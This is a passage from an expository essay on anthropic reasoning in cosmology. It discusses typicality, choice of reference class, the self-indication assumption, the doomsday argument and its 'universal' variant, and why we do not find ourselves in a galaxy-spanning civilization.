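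The example is weaker than it looks. The two-red theory has the same likelihood with typicality as without it, 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), so it wins because it has more red cycles, not because we gave up typicality. By Azhar's own result for fixed theories, typicality can lose only when we don't allow some theory to be combined with it. His main example of such a theory is one with Boltzmann brains, so his calculations lead back to the same dispute.

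### Who has to provide the evidence?

Hartle and Srednicki want evidence before we assume that we are typical, whereas Garriga and Vilenkin would assume it unless there is evidence against it. Garriga and Vilenkin define probability using their ideal reference class, which contains all observers with identical information. Everyone in the class makes the same measurement, different observers get different results, and the probability of a result is the fraction who get it. Before the measurement, nobody in the class can tell which result they will get. This definition also avoids Olum's problem, because the class includes observers who are about to see something different.

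In practice, Garriga and Vilenkin use wider classes of observers. To predict the combined mass of the three kinds of neutrino, for example, they would take all human-like observers who have measured the same values as we have for every other constant. This leaves out facts that may matter, such as how common galaxy clusters are. Some observers will guess wrongly as a result, but Garriga and Vilenkin expect more to be right than wrong. They add that an experimenter who reports a result with an error bar is already treating it as a random draw.

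They also have a separate answer to the Jovian example, based on SIA, the rule that favours theories with more observers. The theory with 99 Jovians for every human has 100 times as many observers as its rival, so your existence multiplies its odds by (H+J)/H, or 100. You then find that you are on Earth, which had a chance of only H/(H+J), or 1 in 100, under that theory. The two factors cancel, so you have learned nothing about whether Jupiter is inhabited.

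The calculation is correct, and it shows that typicality need not lead to the absurd conclusion. But it relies on two disputed assumptions instead of one, and Garriga and Vilenkin adopt SIA only for the sake of the argument. Without SIA, they can say only that a theory with Jovians might deserve a higher prior for some other reason.

They also use typicality to compare the multiverse with the view that the cosmological constant is a brute fact. Their version of that view treats every value up to a limit set by supersymmetry as equally likely, which makes the measured value at least 10^60 times more probable in the multiverse. Assuming typicality lowers the multiverse's probability for the measured value, since Hartle and Srednicki's original rule would give a probability close to 1 for any value that allows observers. The ratio is so large mostly because the brute-fact theory spreads its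 probability over such a wide range. A theory with some reason for a small constant would do far better.

### Does the hat bet settle it?

Vilenkin is surprised that the principle is controversial, because he thinks it is a winning betting strategy. Suppose you arrive at a meeting of the Royal Society and the organizers put a white or black hat on your head. There are no mirrors, but you can see that 80% of the people around you have white hats. You must bet £100 on the colour of your own. If everyone assumes they are typical and bets on white, 80% win, compared with about 50% if everyone tosses a coin.

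This is convincing up to a point, but the guests can see the other hats, while we can't see other civilizations. We have to calculate what fraction of observers measure each value using the same theory of the multiverse that we want to test.

We can change the bet to cover this. Suppose the organizers made either 80% of the hats white or 80% black, and you can see only your own. If everyone bets that their own colour is the common one, 80% win in either case. So the argument does support using typicality to test rival theories, as long as the theories agree on how many observers there are.

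Betting gives no clear answer when the theories disagree about how many observers exist. Suppose that everyone in the solar system bets on the theory that makes their own kind typical. If there are no Jovians, every human wins. If there are 99 Jovians for every human, the Jovians win and the humans lose, so 99% of bettors win. This is weak support for assuming typicality, because the Jovians were betting that Jovians exist, which they already knew. Humans all win or lose together, and there are equally many of them on both theories, so if the theories start out equally probable, betting against Jovians at even odds gives humans no advantage. In the hat game, by contrast, white-hatted people do gain by betting that white is common, because there are four times as many of them when it is.

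Whether the bet justifies the factor H/(H+J) therefore depends on whose winnings we count. We can't use Vilenkin's example to decide whose to count, because everyone at his meeting is there whichever way the bet turns out.

### Does the choice of class matter?

The physicist Lee Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, calls the principle of mediocrity unreliable because a reasonable change to the class can turn an argument for something true into an argument for something false. In Vilenkin's own example, if most of the women at the meeting have black hats, a woman who considers herself a typical guest should bet that her hat is white, but one who considers herself a typical woman should bet on black. Vilenkin says she should use the narrower class. That works if she can see the hats, but in the multiverse we often don't know which of our characteristics are connected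 with the constant we want to predict.

Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, shows that such choices can affect predictions physicists might test. He asks how many kinds of particle make up most of the dark matter, the unseen matter that outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one. In some simple models that take this ratio as given, several kinds contribute substantially if we are typical, whereas one kind can dominate if we are not. If the models don't take the ratio as given, these predictions can be reversed. Finding one dominant kind would therefore not tell us whether we are typical.

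Brewer and colleagues, who imagined Alice from Wales, think the choice of class matters much less than this suggests. Their method, full indexical conditioning, builds on work by the statistician Radford Neal. In 2006 Neal proposed using everything we know about ourselves, but only as evidence that someone with exactly our memories exists. His method needs no reference class and resembles Hartle and Srednicki's original rule, except that Neal had in mind a universe too small to contain duplicates of us. In such a universe, more observers mean more chances for someone exactly like us to exist, so Neal's method favours crowded universes, much as SIA does.

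Brewer and colleagues think Neal's method favours theories with more observers too strongly. Suppose Alice doesn't know the chance that life arises on a habitable planet, and starts by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely. By Neal's method, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above 1 in 1,000. To prevent this, Brewer and colleagues multiply the probability that Alice exists by the probability that she is then the one selected from the reference class. Additional observers raise the first probability and lower the second, and the effects cancel. Alice learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain somebody.

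The same product explains why Alice can widen her class from Wales and the United States to the United Kingdom and North America. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being exactly Alice, so the product is ε times the Welsh share of whichever class she uses. For the wider class, that share splits into two fractions:

Wales / total = (United Kingdom / total) × (Wales / United Kingdom)

When she studies one fraction, including the other does not change her answer. But to estimate what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, she has to include everyone in it. If she includes only herself, there is no selection step and her method becomes the same as Neal's.

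The example leaves much unproved. The fractions separate only if Alice's initial expectations about them are independent. Otherwise an extra term appears, as the paper's appendix shows, and it can change her conclusion. Brewer and colleagues also consider only how to estimate unknown quantities within a model. They set aside the comparison of rival models, which is the subject of much of the dispute about typicality.

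A large enough class doesn't help with the Jovians either. To ask how many Jovians there are, we need a class that includes them, and the factor H/(H+J) then reappears. Brewer and colleagues accept this kind of inference in the real case of red dwarfs, which are much more common than stars like the Sun. They take the fact that we orbit a Sun-like star as evidence that red dwarfs do not host a large majority of life.

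Hartle and Srednicki object that assuming we are typical commits a selection fallacy, because no random draw took place. One reply is that "selection" need not be a physical event. A game-show contestant can give each of three doors a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone chose the door at random. This answers their objection, but the contestant knows that there are three doors, whereas we don't know whether there are any Jovians, and SIA and full indexical conditioning still give different answers about them.

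## What does it imply about how long civilizations last?

We can apply the principle of mediocrity to when we live as well as where. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, nearly all the people who ever live will be born long after us, which would make us unusually early. Brandon Carter, who never published his version, and John Leslie made what is called the doomsday argument, that our being so early makes such a future much less likely than it would otherwise seem.

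### Being born early

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) illustrates the argument with round numbers. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you think the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you could have been any human, your chance of having your particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Your birth rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so taking it into account raises your probability of an early end for humanity from 50% to 99.9%. Even if you had started out 99% sure that the total would be 200 trillion, you would end up 91% sure that it would be 200 billion.

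In general, if a long-lived civilization has R times as many people as a short-lived one, learning that you were born early divides the odds of a long life by R:

P(long | early) / P(short | early) = (1/R) × P(long) / P(short)

For a civilization that fills its galaxy, R could easily be a billion, which would overwhelm almost any initial optimism.

Richard Gott's 1993 argument estimates how long something will last from a single observation at a random moment. Gott (2007) explains in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that if you come across something at a random point in its life, there is a 95% chance that you are in neither the first nor the last 2.5% of it. Its future should then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

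Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his original paper appeared. It was right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, with one case undecided. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, grants the rule a grain of truth but not the universal predictive power Gott claims. Olum explains why it can succeed without being correct. The rule ignores that long-lived things are more likely to be around for us to observe, and it assumes that all orders of magnitude of duration are equally likely beforehand. These two errors roughly cancel for some phenomena, such as long-running Broadway shows, but not for others. For example, the rule gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156, but judging by the records Olum collected, the chance is 78%. We also can't infer much from a species' age about its chances of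 surviving weapons it has only just invented.

*The Noonday Argument*, a parody by Lacki (2021), exposes another weakness. If our position in history is random, we are unlikely to be very near the middle. About 109 billion people have been born, so we can be 95% confident that the number still to come is not between roughly 99 and 120 billion. This result is compatible with trillions of future people. Lacki concludes that being near the beginning is not especially odd. The doomsday argument depends on the Bayesian calculation, in which any particular birth rank becomes less probable as the total population grows.

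### What other civilizations change

Carter and Leslie's argument compares possible futures of one civilization. Vilenkin's multiverse contains infinitely many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived, and we could have been in any of them. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin found in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that in such a multiverse the argument no longer applies to our civilization in particular.

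Let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and let R be how many times more people a long-lived civilization has than a short-lived one. Before you consider your birth rank, the odds that you are in a long-lived civilization are R × f to 1 − f. Learning that you were born early divides these odds by R, leaving f to 1 − f. If a tenth of civilizations are long-lived and R is 1,000, your probability of being in one starts at about 99% and falls to 10%. It falls to exactly the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived because every civilization has the same number of early people, whatever happens later.

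But we don't know f. If long-lived civilizations were common, early people would be a tiny minority of all people, and it would be surprising to be one. Our early birth is therefore evidence that f is small. Knobe and colleagues call this the universal doomsday argument. It also makes our own civilization less likely to last long, but only because we share the prospects of civilizations in general.

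Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, accepts the conclusion but finds a mistake in its derivation. In the equation, the prior probability of "short-lived" refers to a randomly chosen civilization, while the probability of your birth rank refers to your own. Used consistently, the equation would leave the frequency unchanged, as the cancellation above shows. Gerig instead compares theories that give f different values and asks how probable each makes an early birth.

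The distinction between our fate and that of civilizations in general affects which dangers we should worry about. Knobe and colleagues call a particular asteroid on course to hit the Earth a "particular doom". Its orbit is a local accident with no bearing on other civilizations, so our early birth gives us no reason to think such an orbit more likely. But if planets form in a way that usually leaves many asteroids behind, civilizations everywhere die younger. That would be a "universal doom", and our early birth does give us reason to think it more likely. By the same reasoning, we should worry no more than before about whether a specific nearby star will explode, but somewhat more about whether supernovas are deadlier than we think.

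### How bad is universal doomsday?

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, did the calculation with explicit priors for f. They consider only two sizes of civilization. If a short-lived one has one unit of people, the average civilization has 1 − f + fR units, of which one unit is early. The probability of being early is therefore

P(early | f) = 1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

With R at a million, the chance of being early is about 2 in a million if half of civilizations are long-lived, and about 1 in 2 if only one in a million is. Being early is therefore about 250,000 times as likely under the second, more pessimistic theory.

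If every value of f starts out equally likely, however, the effect is fairly mild. Our chance of a long future falls from 50% to about 1/ln R, or 7%, whereas in the traditional argument it would fall to one in a million. The evidence for very small values of f is strong, but a uniform prior gives those values hardly any probability. The traditional result reappears if we assume that all civilizations share the same fate, so that f is either 0 or 1.

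The outlook worsens if civilizations face several independent threats. With three threats and a uniform prior for the fraction of civilizations that survive each, the chance of a long future is 12.5% before applying the principle of mediocrity and about 0.2% after.

Gerig and colleagues also let the number of threats vary. They suppose that half of all civilizations survive each threat, and they compare two priors for the number of threats, each with an expected number of about three. The Gaussian prior quickly drops to almost zero for large numbers of threats, while the exponential prior falls more slowly.

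| Assumption | R | Chance of a long future before the update | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional argument | 1 million | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Uniform prior for f | 1 million | 50% | 7% |
| Three threats, uniform prior for each | 1 million | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian prior (N₀ = 5) | 1 billion | about 45% | 2% |
| Exponential prior (s = 3/4) | 1 billion | 40% | 4 in a million |

The preprint lists starting probabilities of 0.81 and 0.8 for the last two cases, but its own formulas give 0.45 and 0.40. The 0.45 is an approximation, and summing the series directly gives 0.37.

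The two priors look similar, but their results differ by a factor of several thousand because they treat extreme cases differently. If there are 30 threats, only about one civilization in a billion survives them all. The exponential prior gives this case a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the Gaussian less than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Being early can multiply the relative weight of such a case by up to a billion, which is enough to matter under the exponential prior but not under the Gaussian. Nobody has evidence about how likely 30 unknown threats are, so we can't determine from this calculation whether our prospects are poor or almost hopeless. Gerig and colleagues describe a few per cent as the likely limit for the fraction of civilizations that grow large, but their exponential example shows that the figure could easily be far lower.

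### Why aren't we in a large civilization?

Olum draws a more troubling conclusion from the same facts. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If 1% have a planet suitable for colonization and each such planet holds 10 billion people, a civilization that fills the galaxy has a billion times our population. Olum assumes that a tenth of the civilizations existing now are this large. Then only about one observer in a hundred million lives in a small civilization like ours. Physicists would reject a theory if a prediction it made with that level of confidence failed.

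One response is that far fewer than a tenth of civilizations become large. Universal doomsday would lead to this conclusion, but it doesn't explain what stops the rest. For us to be typical, something would have to stop all but about one in a billion. Olum thinks a combination of obstacles is the best explanation available, though he still finds it hard to believe. If only a tenth of civilizations survive nuclear war, a tenth of those survive some later technology, a tenth of those choose to colonize, and so on, nine such steps would be enough.

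Other explanations change which observers exist or which belong in our reference class. The universe might be finite and contain so few civilizations that none has become large, but if one in ten becomes large, there could be only about ten in the whole universe. We might be a lost colony of a large civilization, unaware that we belong to it, but civilizations that stayed unified would probably expand faster and still contain most people. Or advanced civilizations might consist of a single mind, or of beings too different from us to belong in our reference class. This would have to be true of almost all of them, since a few that colonized their galaxies with ordinary individuals would bring the problem back.

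Vilenkin's original rule of counting each civilization once removes the conflict, because on Olum's assumptions nine out of ten existing civilizations are small. Its effect on the doomsday argument is less clear. We can use the rule to predict which civilization we should expect to be in, but not when in its history we should expect to live. Every civilization can ask how long it will last while it is still young. If we are a typical civilization asking this question, we are certain to be early whatever f is, so we learn nothing about our future from being early. With a uniform prior, our chance of a long life stays at 50%.

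But suppose you are also a random member of your civilization. Your chance of being early in a long-lived one is then only 1/R, and its larger population no longer offsets this by making you more likely to be in it. The chance that your civilization is long-lived falls from 50% to about one in a million, as in the traditional argument. Counting civilizations therefore avoids the doomsday conclusion only if we also don't treat our own place in history as random. In the 2013 paper, Vilenkin and his co-authors count individuals instead.

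### Does our existence cancel the argument?

SIA, the rule that your existence favours theories with more observers, removes both the traditional and the universal argument. In the universal version, it multiplies the probability of each theory by the average population of a civilization, 1 + f(R − 1). Learning that you are early divides the probability by the same number, so you end up with whatever you believed about f at the start. *Universal Doomsday* calculates what follows if SIA is false, though its authors disagree about SIA.

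Olum defends SIA with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would say that heads is now 99% likely, since you were certain to be in one of those rooms on heads but had only a 1% chance on tails. Olum says the probability is still 50%. He thinks you should already have favoured tails before seeing your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who could be having your thoughts. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that you were more likely to be in the larger one, and Olum sees no reason to treat people who might have existed differently.

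He adds that rejecting SIA would give us strange powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. We resolve to colonize space and produce an enormous population if it explodes. By the traditional doomsday argument, the explosion is now unlikely, because it would put us among the first tiny fraction of all humans. The same reasoning would apply even if any explosion had already happened and its light had not yet reached us.

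One objection to SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In his thought experiment, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which has a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Benétreau-Dupin notes in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) that Dennis Dieks, who introduced the idea behind SIA, had already raised this objection in 1992.

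Olum would accept the philosopher's conclusion if the theories were equally likely before we count observers. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. We reason similarly when a stranger offers to repay a dollar tomorrow with ten million, since we believe such a promise less the larger it is. This penalty would block the philosopher's conclusion, but Olum has to apply it selectively. If it also lowered the prior of theories with more people in each civilization, it would undo the cancellation and the doomsday argument would return.

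Gerig has a different reply, which also preserves the universal doomsday argument. Suppose that only a finite number of people are possible, and that each person who comes into existence is a random draw from them. In a small universe, more people means a better chance that you exist. In a large enough multiverse, you almost certainly exist already, so adding more people makes no difference. This removes both the philosopher's reason for preferring larger universes and the effect that cancelled the doomsday argument. Gerig compares a theory in which every civilization has ten people with one in which every civilization has a million. If there are enough civilizations for everyone possible to exist, being among the first ten favours the small-civilization theory by 100,000 to one. Gerig acknowledges that the argument fails unless the multiverse contains more people than there are possible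 people.

Lacki points out that the doomsday argument is open to the same objection that critics raise against SIA. It is just as presumptuous, in the opposite direction, because it makes us extremely confident about distant people without observing them. If astronomers found a civilization that spanned its galaxy, a believer in the argument might have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data.

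SIA does less to resolve Olum's puzzle about large civilizations. Under SIA, we keep our original estimate of how common they are, so our early birth is no longer evidence against them. But if they are common, almost everyone still lives in one and we don't.

### Work from 2026

Brewer and colleagues revive the argument as applied to a single species. Their full indexical conditioning makes the likelihood of a total human population N proportional to 1/N, as long as N is at least our birth rank. They call this a modest factor that strong evidence can outweigh. It is modest when the totals being compared are similar, but it is a factor of a billion when one future has a billion times as many people as another. They also accept the strange consequence that if Alice were the last human alive, her position would be evidence that few people had lived before her. They reply that every statistical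 method misleads people with unusual data, and that she would know a great deal about the past anyway.

Their calculation covers only humans and our extinct relatives, and including other civilizations changes the answer. Alice's share of all observers is her share of humanity multiplied by humanity's share of all observers. The first is 1/N. If other civilizations vastly outnumber us however large N is, the second is proportional to N, so the product hardly depends on N. Knobe and colleagues found this cancellation. It also limits the claim that any reference class large enough for the question will do, because humanity seems large enough for a question about how many humans there will be, yet a wider class gives a very different answer.

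Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, considers a universe in which some civilizations release self-replicating machines. If the machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one launch per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Kipping assumes that the regions they fill produce no more observers like us. Under that assumption, expansion doesn't create the huge populations behind Olum's puzzle, and typical observers live in places the machines haven't reached. Kipping also says that there is still no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning.

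SIA favours an intermediate rate of launches in this model. If civilizations that could launch machines are rare, there are few observers, and if they are common, the machines leave little room for anyone else. If observers and launches become more common together, the number of observers now is greatest when the machines have filled about 63% of the universe. Kipping treats this as a rough guide, because the model leaves out the births and deaths of stars and how long civilizations last.
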